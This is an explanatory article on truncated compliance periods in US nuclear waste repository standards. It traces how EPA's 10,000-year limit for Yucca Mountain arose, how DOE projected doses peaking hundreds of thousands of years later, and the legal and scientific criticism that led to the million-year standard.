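# Truncated compliance periods in nuclear waste repository standards

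## How a nuclear waste repository is judged safe

A nuclear waste repository is a set of deep underground tunnels meant to hold highly radioactive waste permanently. Before it opens, its operator must show that the radiation dose to people will stay below a set limit for a specified time, called the compliance period. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first set this period at 10,000 years for the proposed US repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, although the project's own models predicted that doses would peak much later. A federal court struck down the 10,000-year period in 2004. In 2008, the EPA replaced it with a period of one million years, with a higher dose limit after the first 10,000 years.

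EPA at first used a truncated compliance period, one that ends before the time of greatest expected harm. The repository is still only a proposal, and the 2008 limits remain in force, according to EPA's web page *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, updated in March 2026.

### Spent fuel and deep burial

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Once the reactions have consumed a certain share of the uranium, the fuel is no longer useful and operators remove it as spent fuel. According to EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), spent fuel contains leftover uranium, fission products such as caesium-137 and strontium-90, and elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit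 ruling that ended the 10,000-year compliance period, puts the amount US reactors had produced by 2003 at about 49,000 metric tons. Most of it was still at the power plants. The weapons programme also left high-level waste, the highly radioactive residue of dissolving spent fuel to recover particular materials.

How long nuclear waste stays dangerous depends on the half-lives of the radioactive substances in it. A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to decay. *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government, gives the half-lives of several of these substances. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so only about a thousandth of it remains after 300 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,360 years, so three-quarters of it remains after 10,000 years. Neptunium-237 has a half-life of 2.2 million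 years. Iodine-129 has a half-life of 17 million years, so only about 4 per cent of it decays in a million years.

Scientists settled on burying nuclear waste in deep rock after rejecting the polar ice caps and a rocket into the sun. Most of the waste's original radioactivity should decay while the barriers hold, but the National Academies expected some of the longer-lived substances to reach the living environment eventually, perhaps after tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The regulator therefore has to decide how much may escape and who may be exposed to it. Some members of the public asked for a limit of zero at Yucca Mountain, but EPA replied that current technology might not be able to guarantee no releases over 10,000 years or more.

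Yucca Mountain is a desert ridge of tuff, a rock made of compacted volcanic ash, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The design that the D.C. Circuit described would hold up to 70,000 metric tons of waste, nine-tenths of it spent fuel from commercial power plants and the rest from the weapons programme. The waste would lie in more than fifty tunnels, each over 16 feet wide and 2,000 feet long, about 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. The operator would seal every opening decades or centuries after the first waste went in.

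The repository's engineered barriers are the solid waste itself (uranium oxide fuel, or high-level waste melted into glass), the metal packages that enclose it, and the drip shields above the packages that keep water off. The natural barriers are the dry rock, which limits how much water can reach the packages, and minerals called zeolites, which can trap some escaping radioactive material and slow it down.

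Rainwater would seep down through the mountain, and the waste packages would corrode until they failed. The more mobile radioactive substances would then leave quickly and the less soluble ones slowly. They would travel down through the unsaturated rock to the groundwater, which would carry them generally southward to wells where people pump it up. A little radioactive carbon would leave as gas and disperse around the globe. EPA expected groundwater to be the main route to people, and expected most of the dose to come from eating food grown with it.

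### Who sets the limit, who licenses and who builds

Congress split the work among three federal agencies. EPA writes the health standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts that standard into its licensing rules and decides whether a proposed repository meets it. The Department of Energy (DOE) chooses and studies the site, applies for the licence, and would build, run and close the repository. The NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009), for example, added EPA's revised limit to the licensing rules some months after EPA published it.

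The main dates are these:

- 1982: The Nuclear Waste Policy Act makes DOE, EPA and NRC responsible for permanent disposal.
- 1985: EPA issues a general standard for repositories anywhere in the country.
- 1987: Congress tells DOE to study Yucca Mountain and no other site.
- 1992: The Energy Policy Act orders a separate EPA standard for Yucca Mountain, "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences.
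- 1995: The Academy delivers its report.
- 2001: EPA issues the Yucca Mountain standard, with a compliance period of 10,000 years.
- 2004: The D.C. Circuit vacates that period.
- 2008: DOE applies to NRC for a licence in June, and EPA issues the million-year standard in the autumn.

### From dose to cancer risk

US rules state radiation doses in rem, a unit that accounts for how sensitive different organs are. A millirem (mrem) is a thousandth of a rem. Most other countries use the sievert, which equals 100 rem, so 100 mrem is 1 millisievert. A typical American receives about 300 mrem a year from natural sources, two-thirds of it from radon gas.

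To turn a dose into a risk, EPA assumes that every added unit of dose adds the same chance of cancer, however small the dose. It uses a fatal cancer risk of 5.75 in 10,000 per rem. At a limit of 15 mrem (0.015 rem) a year, the risk is 0.015 times 0.000575, or about 8.6 in a million for each year of exposure. At 100 mrem a year, it is 5.75 in 100,000. Both risk figures appear in EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008) reports critics' calculation that 100 mrem a year over a 70-year lifetime means a risk of about 4 in 1,000.

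EPA illustrated the slope with 100,000 people who each receive 100 mrem. Five or six of them would die of cancer as a result, on top of roughly 20,000 who would die of cancer anyway. Because cancers from radiation look like any others, researchers may never be able to detect those five or six in health studies. Scientists therefore estimate the slope from people who received much larger doses, mainly the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the estimate is uncertain. One analysis that EPA cites found that the true risk could be anywhere from 1.5 times higher to 4.8 times lower than the estimate, which for 15 mrem a year means between about 2 and 13 in a million. The data also cannot rule out a threshold below which radiation does no harm.

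### What a standard has to settle

Under the 2001 rule, DOE had to use a performance assessment to show a reasonable expectation that, for 10,000 years after disposal, the "reasonably maximally exposed individual" would receive no more than 15 mrem a year from the undisturbed repository. Separate limits cover groundwater and the case of someone drilling into the waste. In setting the individual dose limit, EPA chose whom to protect, where that person lives, what quantity to limit, at what level, for how long, and how sure the regulator must be. It could have made most of these choices differently.

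The reasonably maximally exposed individual, or RMEI, is a hypothetical person near Yucca Mountain whose habits put them at the high end of local exposure. EPA modelled this person on the present residents of Amargosa Valley, a farming town in the path of the groundwater. The RMEI may keep a garden but earns a living elsewhere, eats some local food, and drinks two litres of well water a day. That figure is high because most people get some of what they drink from outside the area. The well is about 18 kilometres from the repository, above the most contaminated part of the groundwater and outside the "controlled area", a zone of up to 300 square kilometres around the repository where the limits do not apply.

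Some commenters wanted the RMEI to be a subsistence farmer living entirely off the contaminated land, but EPA answered that it knew of none in the valley. The Paiute and Shoshone tribes asked EPA to count their traditional uses of the area. EPA replied that the springs involved were about 30 kilometres away and drew on a deeper aquifer, so the RMEI would receive a larger dose than people using the springs. The National Academies had recommended protecting a "critical group", the people at highest risk. Its version allowed for the chance that members' wells would miss the contamination, and EPA worried that people with little or no dose would lower the group's average.

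No one can say what people will eat or where they will live in 5,000 years. EPA therefore requires DOE to assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they are today, while varying geology, water flow and climate within cautious bounds. The RMEI is a hypothetical person used to assess the repository, and the calculated dose is not a forecast for any future resident.

A regulator can limit either the harm to people or the amount of radioactive material that leaves the repository. The containment requirement in EPA's 1985 general standard limited releases, capping the total over 10,000 years. EPA derived the cap by accepting 1,000 fatal cancers over that time from a repository holding 100,000 metric tons. A release limit is easier to apply in licensing because nobody has to trace each substance from the rock to people's food. The National Academies objected that such a limit doesn't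 show how much harm the releases would do. They preferred a limit on each person's risk, which would not need rewriting if scientists revised the cancer slope, the estimated cancer risk per unit of dose. But Congress had called for a limit on individual dose, so EPA set one. Dose and risk limits differ little in practice, since the slope converts dose into risk.

Science does not determine the dose limit, and commenters proposed values from zero to 70 mrem a year. International guidance recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 100 mrem a year from all sources, excluding natural background and medical care, and that governments allot each source only a share of that total. EPA's limit of 15 mrem a year was 15 per cent of the 100 mrem total.

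Nobody can test a repository for 10,000 years, so DOE relies on performance assessment, a computer model that simulates how waste moves from corroding packages into drinking water. DOE runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Each run yields a different dose, and NRC compares the mean dose with the limit. A few very high doses can raise the mean substantially. If 99 runs gave 1 mrem and one gave 5,000 mrem, the mean would be about 51 mrem and the repository would fail a 15 mrem limit, even though the median dose would be 1 mrem.

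NRC must examine the data and assumptions behind the number, as well as the number itself, and reach a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will comply. For waste in storage, EPA used the phrase "reasonable assurance" instead, because far more certainty is possible while staff are present and instruments are running.

### How the length of time changes the other choices

Changing the compliance period changes the effect of a standard's other settings, most plainly the dose limit. A repository passes if the mean dose stays at or below the limit in every year of the period. Adding years can only add chances to fail, so a longer period with the same limit makes the standard stricter. A short period with a low limit can be far more lenient than it looks, because no limit applies after the period ends. The 2001 rule required DOE to calculate the peak dose, the highest yearly dose whenever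 it occurred, and publish it in the environmental impact statement, but set no limit on it.

The length of the compliance period matters even more when a standard caps total releases, because the cap applies to the whole period. A limit of a thousand deaths over 10,000 years allows an average of one death every ten years. The same limit over a million years would allow an average of one every thousand years, making it a hundred times as strict.

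EPA recounts that Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academies' committee, told a Senate committee in 2006 that the time horizon and the person to be protected are "intimately connected". The RMEI always draws water from the most contaminated place, so a million-year test assumes that somebody is living there when contamination is at its worst. Fri thought that keeping the RMEI while lengthening the period risked "excessive conservatism". One could answer that a standard meant to protect the most exposed person should make that assumption.

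Safety is generally harder to prove further into the future, but the difficulty doesn't increase steadily. The National Academies pointed out that estimates of total releases are very uncertain early on, when they depend on how fast the waste packages are failing, and become less uncertain once all the packages have failed. A longer compliance period can therefore extend into a time when these estimates are less uncertain.

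The compliance period also determines which barriers are tested. Very little waste can escape while the packages are intact, so a period that ends before they corrode mostly tests the metal packages, while a longer one also tests the rock. EPA called the failure of the engineered barriers, particularly the waste packages, the predominant factor in the timing and size of the peak dose.

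## When radiation doses from a repository would peak

Nuclear waste in a repository is most radioactive when it is first buried, but DOE's models project that the highest dose to people would come hundreds of thousands of years later. The metal packages keep water off the waste for much longer than the most intense radioactivity lasts. When the packages fail, a smaller amount of very long-lived material remains, and groundwater can carry it to a well.

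### From a sealed package to a well

In the first few centuries the waste is hot, mainly because caesium-137 and strontium-90 decay quickly. Both almost disappear, along with most of the early heat, while the packages are still sealed.

DOE's *Environmental Consequences of Long-Term Repository Performance*, a chapter of its 2002 environmental impact statement, describes each package as an inner cylinder of stainless steel, which provides strength, and an outer cylinder of Alloy 22, a nickel-based metal that corrodes very slowly. The drip shield above is titanium, and using two different corrosion-resistant metals makes it less likely that a single set of conditions will destroy both. Little water reaches the shield or the package, because most of the roughly 170 millimetres of rain and snow that falls on the mountain each year runs off or evaporates before it can seep down through the rock.

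DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in its 2008 licence application, separately models several ways that waste packages can fail. Corrosion can crack the lid welds, and it also thins the whole wall until holes open. Earthquakes can dent a package, and the strained metal around the dent may then crack. A few packages may leave the factory with undetected defects, and the model treats those packages as open from the start. If molten rock rises into the tunnels, DOE assumes that it ruins every package and drip shield in the repository.

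Radioactive material can only diffuse slowly through a crack, along thin films of water, whereas a larger hole lets water flow in and carry material out. In the 2008 model, corrosion rarely opens holes before about 600,000 years, so for most of the time the waste escapes mainly through cracks.

Technetium-99 and iodine-129 dissolve easily and do not stick to rock, so they leave soon after a package cracks. Their dose depends on how many packages are failing at the time. Plutonium and neptunium dissolve poorly and stick to the rust inside the package, and their dose keeps growing as damage accumulates because it depends on the total area of all the openings so far. Some plutonium travels on colloids, particles small enough to stay suspended in water, and part of that plutonium passes through the rock with little delay.

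The fraction of a substance left when the packages fail depends on its half-life. If the half-life is T years, the fraction left after t years is (1/2)^(t/T). The table applies this formula to the half-lives that DOE used in 2008. It leaves out new atoms produced by the decay of other substances.

| Substance | Half-life (years) | Left after 10,000 years | Left after 400,000 years | Left after 1 million years |
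|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 | 5,720 | 30% | none | none |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 | 75% | 0.001% | none |
| Technetium-99 | 213,000 | 97% | 27% | 4% |
| Plutonium-242 | 375,000 | 98% | 48% | 16% |
| Neptunium-237 | 2.14 million | 99.7% | 88% | 72% |
| Iodine-129 | 15.7 million | over 99.9% | 98% | 96% |

DOE uses a slightly shorter half-life for iodine-129 than the 17 million years in the National Academies' report. If a package lasts 10,000 years, the caesium and most of the carbon-14 decay inside it, but almost none of the neptunium or iodine does. Decay can also create new hazards. Radium-226 has a half-life of only 1,600 years, but the decay of uranium-234 and thorium-230 keeps producing it, and in the 2008 model it is the third-largest source of dose after a million years.

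### Why the packages set the date

The delay between burial and dose is the time a package stays closed plus the time its contents take to reach the well 18 kilometres away. One of DOE's scenarios lets us estimate the travel time separately. In it, somebody looking for water drills through a package 200,000 years after closure without noticing, and leaves a borehole running down to the water table. DOE calculated that the median dose would peak about 2,500 years later. The dose is tiny, about 0.01 mrem a year, because the driller has opened only one package. The borehole bypasses the rock between the tunnels and the water table, so waste that takes the ordinary route would probably need more than 2,500 years.

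The ordinary route does not seem to take much longer for the mobile substances. In DOE's 2002 projection, technetium-99, carbon-14 and iodine-129 from a few defective packages reached the well within 10,000 years of closure and produced almost all of the dose there in that period.

The 2008 application includes a reference case with no earthquakes, volcanoes or defective packages. In that case, the chance that any package has failed stays below 5 per cent until about 170,000 years, and the chance of any dose at the well stays below 5 per cent until about 160,000 years. Travel through the rock adds too little time to be visible at this scale. Plutonium and neptunium travel more slowly because minerals hold them back, but they too can't escape until a package opens.

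According to EPA's 2001 economic assessment of the Yucca Mountain rule, the repository's 1988 design used a small, thin-walled canister and relied more on the rock, because planners expected groundwater to take tens of thousands of years to reach people. Over the next 12 years, DOE studied the site and came to rely mainly on large, multi-walled packages and drip shields. Some uncertainties about the rock might have remained however long DOE studied it, and better packages made the repository less dependent on resolving them.

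Climate also affects the dose. Calcite in Devils Hole, a water-filled fissure about 40 kilometres from the mountain, records 500,000 years of cold and warm periods alternating in cycles that average 100,000 years. DOE repeated an idealised version of that cycle into the future and assumed that the site's climate will never be drier than it is today. The resulting dose curve had several peaks at changes in climate from about 200,000 years onward, and the highest dose usually fell in a wetter period.

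### How a performance assessment produces a dose curve

Nobody knows exactly how fast Alloy 22 corrodes or when the next large earthquake will come. A performance assessment has to turn such unknowns into a dose for each year. In the 2008 application, DOE divided them into two kinds. Some, such as the date of an earthquake, are matters of chance that no research can settle. Others, such as the corrosion rate, have a true value that researchers have not pinned down. The calculation then ran in five steps:

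1. Choose one value for every poorly known quantity, drawing from the range that experts and experiments support.
2. Keep those values fixed and calculate the yearly dose in many possible futures. For earthquakes in the first 10,000 years, DOE used 30 futures, made by combining six dates for an earthquake with five amounts of damage. Weight each future by its probability and average them. The result is one curve of expected dose against time.
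3. Go back to the first step and choose new values, until there are 300 curves.
4. Do the same for each type of event, and add the doses together.
5. For each year, take the mean and the median of the 300 totals. Also report the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose 270 of the 300 curves.

DOE checked that the result did not depend on which values happened to be sampled by repeating the calculation with three separate sets of 300 values. In some cases it also increased the number of futures to see whether the curves changed. These checks show that the sample was large enough, but they cannot establish that the ranges in the first step were right.

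Averaging doses over possible futures can make a severe but unlikely event look mild. Suppose, for illustration, that molten rock entering the repository would expose people to 60 mrem a year from then on. DOE puts the chance of such an event at about 1.7 per cent over a million years. By the end of that time, it would add about 1 mrem a year to the expected dose (0.017 times 60). But people would receive no dose from the event in about 98 futures out of 100, and 60 mrem a year in the other two.

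### Which events the model includes

A model cannot include everything that might happen, so DOE began with a long list of features, events and processes and removed items from it. It could drop an item if the regulations excluded it, if its effect on the dose would be insignificant, or if it was too improbable. The probability threshold is one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million per year.

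The molten rock scenario is barely probable enough to stay on the list. DOE estimates its probability at 1.7 in 100 million per year, based on the judgement of an expert panel convened in 1995. EPA used a figure of 1.6 in 100 million in 2001 and remarked that a very small downward revision would remove the scenario. It also thought DOE had exaggerated the consequences.

In the 2008 projection, molten rock accounts for 27 per cent of the mean dose at 10,000 years and about half of it at one million. If the experts had settled on half the probability, DOE could have left the event out, and the projected mean dose at one million years would have been roughly half as large.

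The threshold also becomes more lenient as the period lengthens. An event with a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over 10,000 years, but about a 1 in 100 chance over a million years. DOE may therefore leave out an event with nearly a 1 in 100 chance of happening during the longer period.

According to NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review*, a staff history of the licensing work, a 2002 rule defined a separate category of "unlikely" events, which have less than one chance in 10, but at least one in 10,000, of occurring within 10,000 years. DOE may ignore these events when it checks compliance with the groundwater limits or analyzes the drilling scenario, but it must include them when it checks compliance with the main limit on individual dose.

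A longer compliance period means that the analysis must cover more earthquakes. DOE expected about four potentially damaging earthquakes in 10,000 years and about 430 in a million years, though most of these would do no damage to an intact package. Packages of commercial spent fuel, about 70 per cent of the total, have about one chance in 19,000 of earthquake damage in the first 10,000 years. The other 30 per cent, which hold DOE's own spent fuel together with glass waste, are more vulnerable.

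DOE could therefore leave the commercial packages out of its earthquake calculation for the first 10,000 years without changing the result much. For the million-year calculation, it had to include them, along with the combined effects of corrosion and repeated shaking. A test that ended at 10,000 years would have covered very little of how most of the packages fail.

### DOE's projections in 2002 and 2008

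DOE revised its projections several times as the design and the models changed. The two most relevant here are in the 2002 environmental impact statement and the 2008 licence application. Both used 300 sets of uncertain inputs and projected doses over a million years.

The 2002 model contained nearly 12,000 packages. It tracked 26 of the more than 200 radioactive substances in the waste, chosen to cover at least 95 per cent of the dose. DOE found that the mean dose in the first 10,000 years would reach at most 0.00002 mrem a year, or 1/750,000 of the 15 mrem limit. All of that dose came from a few packages with manufacturing defects. The other packages stayed sealed for much longer, and it took about 250,000 years for most of them to fail. When the dose peaked, neptunium-237 contributed 61 per cent of it.

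According to the Congressional Research Service, environmental groups objected to the 10,000-year compliance period because DOE had projected that releases would peak after about 400,000 years.

In the 2008 application, the highest mean dose in the first 10,000 years was 0.24 mrem a year, and the median was about half that. Over the rest of the million years, the highest median dose was 0.96 mrem a year. DOE compared the median for this later period with a limit of 350 mrem a year because EPA's 2005 proposal was still the latest version of the rule when DOE did the work.

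| | 2002 impact statement | 2008 licence application |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean dose in the first 10,000 years | 0.00002 mrem/yr | 0.24 mrem/yr |
| Main cause of that dose | Packages with manufacturing defects | Earthquakes (71%) and molten rock (27%) |
| Highest doses after 10,000 years | Several peaks from about 200,000 years onward | Mean highest at 1 million years; highest median 0.96 mrem/yr |
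| Main substances at the highest later dose | Neptunium-237 (61%), plutonium-242 (13%) | Plutonium-242 and neptunium-237 (52% together) |
| Package failure | Most failed after about 250,000 years | Corrosion alone cracks 57% by 1 million years |

The 2008 mean dose was highest in the last year of the calculation, so DOE's model does not show when the dose would start to fall or how high it would rise first. In 2002, DOE had justified stopping at a million years by saying that decay would keep lowering the dose from then on. That is harder to argue when the dose is still rising. The mean dose for the first 10,000 years was also highest in the last year of that period.

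The projected dose for the first 10,000 years rose 12,000-fold between the 2002 and 2008 projections, mostly because DOE counted different causes of release. The main 2002 result left volcanic activity to a separate analysis, and only defective packages released anything in that period. The 2008 total included the effects of molten rock and of earthquakes cracking the packages. It was still about one-sixtieth of the limit.

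Other changes tended to lower the later doses. In the 2002 model, the contaminated water mixed into about 2,000 acre-feet a year (roughly 2.5 million cubic metres), the amount a small group of farms might use. NRC's rule called for 3,000 acre-feet, which dilutes the waste more and cuts the dose by a third. An international peer review had also urged DOE to adopt newer factors for converting radioactive intake into dose. DOE estimated that this would reduce the peak about fourfold. Together, the two adjustments would divide the 2002 peak by about six without changing anything in the mountain. In the 2008 model, the waste packages also lasted longer, so waste escaped more gradually and more of it decayed before escaping.

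NRC later did its own calculation for places farther along the groundwater's path. It found a peak of 1.3 mrem a year over a million years, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. That is the same order of magnitude as DOE's result, but it is not an independent check on the dose to the RMEI, who lives closer to the repository.

### Corrosion data and drip shields

All these dates depend on metal surviving for far longer than anyone can test it. DOE wrote in 2002 that the average corrosion rate of the outer package wall was very low but highly uncertain, and acknowledged that some data were missing because the tests would take impractically long. In the 2008 reference case, most of the uncertainty in the dose came from one quantity describing how the corrosion of Alloy 22 changes with temperature.

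Estimates of when waste packages would first fail have changed considerably. An earlier DOE model put the first corrosion failure at about 50,000 years on a middle estimate and about 12,000 years on a pessimistic one, which is still 2,000 years after the compliance period would have ended. A separate DOE analysis allowed for up to three packages failing before 10,000 years because of faulty heat treatment of a weld. By 2008, the estimated chance of any corrosion failure stayed below 5 per cent until about 170,000 years. The 12,000-year and 170,000-year figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the corrosion model.

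DOE calculated that the drip shields, made of titanium 15 millimetres thick, would corrode through at about 300,000 years, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 280,000 and 312,000 years. That is a narrow range for so distant a date. The model does not include differences between parts of the repository, so every shield corrodes through at the same time. Earthquakes and falling rock make the shields fail somewhat earlier.

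DOE planned to install the shields just before closing the repository, which could be decades or centuries after the first waste package arrived. The projections therefore assume that a future government will pay for the shields and install them properly.

DOE examined what would happen if defects caused some shields to fail immediately. These failures added about 0.1 per cent or less to the mean dose in the first 10,000 years and even less later. But this result covers a small number of defective shields, weighted by the low probability of a defect, so it is not an estimate of the dose without any shields.

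The packages could also last longer than DOE expects. EPA thought in 2001 that DOE's earlier assessments had been extremely cautious about early package failures, and noted that the repository still passed easily. If the packages do last longer, the peak would come later and would probably be lower. An extra 375,000 years would halve the remaining plutonium-242 but reduce the neptunium-237 by only about a tenth.

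### How a cutoff rewards delay

The late peak matters because an operator can meet a time-limited dose standard either by reducing the dose or by delaying it until the standard no longer applies. To illustrate the difference, suppose two hypothetical designs each produce a dose that stays constant once it begins.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Dose begins | Year 5,000 | Year 12,000 |
| Yearly dose from then on | 20 mrem | 400 mrem |
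| Fatal cancer risk per year of exposure | About 1 in 87,000 | About 1 in 4,300 |
| 15 mrem limit, ending at 10,000 years | Fails | Passes |
| 15 mrem limit, covering a million years | Fails | Fails |

The risk figures are based on EPA's estimate of fatal cancers per rem. Design B starts leaking 7,000 years after Design A, but from then on it is twenty times as dangerous every year. The sum of the yearly doses to whoever is living by the well becomes larger for B than for A at about year 12,370, less than 400 years after B's first release. Over a million years, B's total is about twenty times A's.

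The 10,000-year test nevertheless rejects A and accepts B. To pass, A's operator could cut the dose from 20 mrem to 15, which would help everyone who ever uses the well. Or it could buy packages that last about 5,000 years longer, which would delay the dose without reducing it. Either change would meet the standard, so the operator has an incentive to choose the cheaper one.

Delay has some value because radioactive material decays in the meantime, but how much depends on the half-life. An extra 5,000 years removes about 13 per cent of the plutonium-239, less than 2 per cent of the technetium-99 and less than 0.2 per cent of the neptunium-237. For the substances that dominate the late peak, a delay of a few thousand years changes who receives the dose but barely reduces it.

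Both designs are simplifications. In a real repository, packages would fail one after another, so the dose would climb gradually instead of jumping to 400 mrem in a single year. The 2002 projection still roughly resembled Design B, with almost no dose before 10,000 years and peaks long after that.

It is harder to establish whether the cutoff influenced the design. EPA denied that it did. Its economic assessment attributes the stronger packages and the drip shields to what DOE learned about the site, to advice from outside reviewers such as the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, and to the wish to reduce uncertainty. EPA argued in part that the main elements of its standards had barely changed since 1985, while the design had changed a great deal. But this also means that DOE's engineers knew about the 10,000-year limit throughout their shift from relying on the rock to relying on the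 packages.

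## The 10,000-year limit and the case for and against it

EPA set the 10,000-year limit in a 1985 rule for repositories anywhere in the country, and it wanted a period long enough to favour sites with good rock. Congress singled out Yucca Mountain two years later, and in 2001 EPA applied the same limit to that site. By then a committee of the National Academies had advised against the limit, and most of EPA's reasons for it were new.

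### The general standard of 1985

In October 1976 President Ford ordered a major expansion of federal work on waste disposal, and EPA took on writing the environmental standards. EPA's Federal Register notice (1985) describes what followed. EPA held public workshops in 1977 and 1978, proposed a rule in December 1982, and received 83 substantive comments. Its Science Advisory Board reviewed the technical work and made 46 findings and recommendations. EPA missed the January 1984 deadline Congress had set, and the Natural Resources Defense Council and four other environmental groups then sued. EPA settled by agreeing to finish in 1985. The rule is 40 CFR Part 191, or Part 191 for short.

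Part 191 contained four kinds of requirement for disposal:

- The containment requirement capped total releases for 10,000 years.
- A dose limit protected individuals for 1,000 years, at 25 mrem a year to the whole body or 75 mrem to any organ.
- Limits on contamination protected a narrow class of irreplaceable groundwater, also for 1,000 years.
- A set of precautions included permanent markers, lasting records, and the use of both engineered and natural barriers.

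EPA's *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for the Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear* (1993), a later revision of the rule, explains why the periods differed. EPA chose 10,000 years for the cap on releases because it thought this was long enough to encourage the use of sites whose natural features would isolate the waste. It chose 1,000 years for the dose limit because its calculations suggested that this was long enough to make operators use good engineered barriers at sites where a lot of groundwater flowed through the repository. With a shorter period, operators could have done without those barriers even at such sites.

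EPA picked each period for its effect on the people choosing sites and designing barriers. For that purpose, a period only has to be long enough to separate good sites and designs from bad ones. EPA did not mention the timing of the highest doses in either explanation.

### How the containment requirement works

EPA first studied how well mined repositories could perform, then set the cap at a level it thought they could meet without much extra cost or difficulty. That work produced the target of no more than 1,000 deaths over the 10,000 years. EPA defended the target by comparing it with the harm the uranium in the fuel would have caused if it had stayed in the ground as ore. The First Circuit quoted EPA's estimate in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) that a complying repository would pose no more risk than the midpoint of the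 range for unmined ore.

In a footnote to the Federal Register notice, EPA calls the figure of 1,000 deaths a speculative calculation, meant mainly for comparing levels of risk. Operators do not have to count deaths themselves. They compare projected releases with a table that gives a limit for each radioactive substance in curies, a unit of radioactivity. The limit for uranium is 100 curies for every 1,000 metric tons of heavy metal in the waste. A repository holding 100,000 metric tons could therefore release 10,000 curies of uranium over 10,000 years, or an average of one curie a year.

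Nobody can be certain how much will escape, so EPA stated the cap in terms of probability. According to the regulation's text in EPA's *Containment requirements* (2006), the total releases over 10,000 years must have:

- less than 1 chance in 10 of exceeding the cap, and
- less than 1 chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times the cap.

If a performance assessment simulates 10,000 equally likely futures, the standard allows fewer than 1,000 of them to exceed the cap and fewer than 10 to exceed ten times the cap. By EPA's rough conversion to deaths, a repository for 100,000 metric tons must have less than a 10 per cent chance of causing more than 1,000 deaths and less than a 0.1 per cent chance of causing more than 10,000.

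The permitted probability falls a hundredfold when the release grows tenfold, so the rule is stricter for large releases than for small ones. But it has no third threshold, so once a release exceeds ten times the cap, its size makes no further difference. The mean dose used for Yucca Mountain keeps increasing as releases get larger.

EPA also wrote into the 1985 regulation that projections over such a long time would involve "substantial uncertainties" and that ordinary proof was unobtainable. It kept the limit but asked for less proof, requiring only a reasonable expectation of compliance.

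A cap on total releases does not control where the material goes, so it can allow high doses to individuals even within the 10,000 years it covers. EPA's 1982 proposal had no limit on individual dose after disposal. Commenters persuaded EPA that this was a mistake, because total releases could stay under the cap while someone with a well near the repository received several thousand mrem a year. EPA added an individual dose limit that applied for 1,000 years, a period that was soon challenged in court.

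### The 1987 case and the 1,000-year limit

Maine, Vermont and three environmental groups challenged Part 191, and Minnesota and Texas later brought separate cases. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the cases together in July 1987. It upheld the 10,000-year period, as the D.C. Circuit later noted. That period then applied only to the cap on releases. The First Circuit sent the limit on individual doses, which applied for 1,000 years, back to EPA.

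EPA had argued that better engineered barriers could protect individuals for longer than 1,000 years but would do little for the population as a whole. The court found this inadequate because EPA had added the dose limit to protect individuals, which made the effect on the whole population irrelevant. A family using a contaminated well 2,000 years after closure could receive a large dose even if total deaths across the country barely changed. By the same reasoning, a regulator that sets any time limit on a protection needs a reason connected to the protection's purpose.

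The court also found that EPA had not explained why its dose limit differed from the rules under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and that it had given the public too little notice of the groundwater limits. The court vacated all of Part 191, although most of it was unchallenged or upheld. It restored the rules for storage two months later, but the disposal rules stayed out of force for five years. In October 1992 Congress reinstated everything except the parts the court had faulted, and exempted Yucca Mountain from the disposal rules.

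EPA's draft replacement standard, which it handed out at an industry workshop in February 1992, extended the individual and groundwater limits to 10,000 years. It also required projections of individual protection for 100,000 years, according to Taylor in *Notes on Workshop Discussing EPA HLW Standards*, which the NRC's executive director for operations circulated.

EPA issued its revision in December 1993, limiting individual doses for 10,000 years. Its first reason was that the waste would stay radioactive for many thousands of years. That is a good reason to go beyond 1,000 years, but it does not explain stopping at 10,000, when most of the neptunium and iodine would remain.

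| | 1985 general standard | 1993 revision | 2001 Yucca Mountain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total releases | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | No cap |
| Limit on individual dose | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |

The revision also changed EPA's position on what models could do. In 1985, EPA thought that demonstrating compliance with a dose limit beyond 1,000 years was probably too hard for the assessment methods of the day. In 1993, it required that demonstration for 10,000 years.

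### What the National Academies' committee advised

In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether a limit on individual doses would protect the public, whether people could be relied on to guard the repository after it closed, and whether scientists could predict the chance that somebody would break into it over 10,000 years. Congress did not ask how long the standard should apply. But the report's opening chapter, *Introduction* (National Academies Press), explains that Congress had left the committee free to consider other issues, and the committee took up this one.

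The committee, under Robert Fri, had 15 members. It held five open meetings and invited more than 50 scientists and engineers to them. Its advice appeared as the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), the Council being the Academies' operating arm. The argument about time has three steps:

1. Scientists can assess most physical and geological aspects of the repository for as long as the site's geology stays stable, which is about a million years.
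2. Some of the important exposures might not happen for several hundred thousand years.
3. The operator should therefore have to show compliance at the time of greatest risk, as long as that time falls within the period of geologic stability.

The committee found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years "or any other value", and warned that a 10,000-year limit might be inconsistent with protecting public health. It also repeated a criticism from an earlier National Research Council study, which the D.C. Circuit quotes. The Council had said in that study that the cutoff made compliance "rather easy", and had been unable to see how such a calculation could support a finding of no unreasonable risk.

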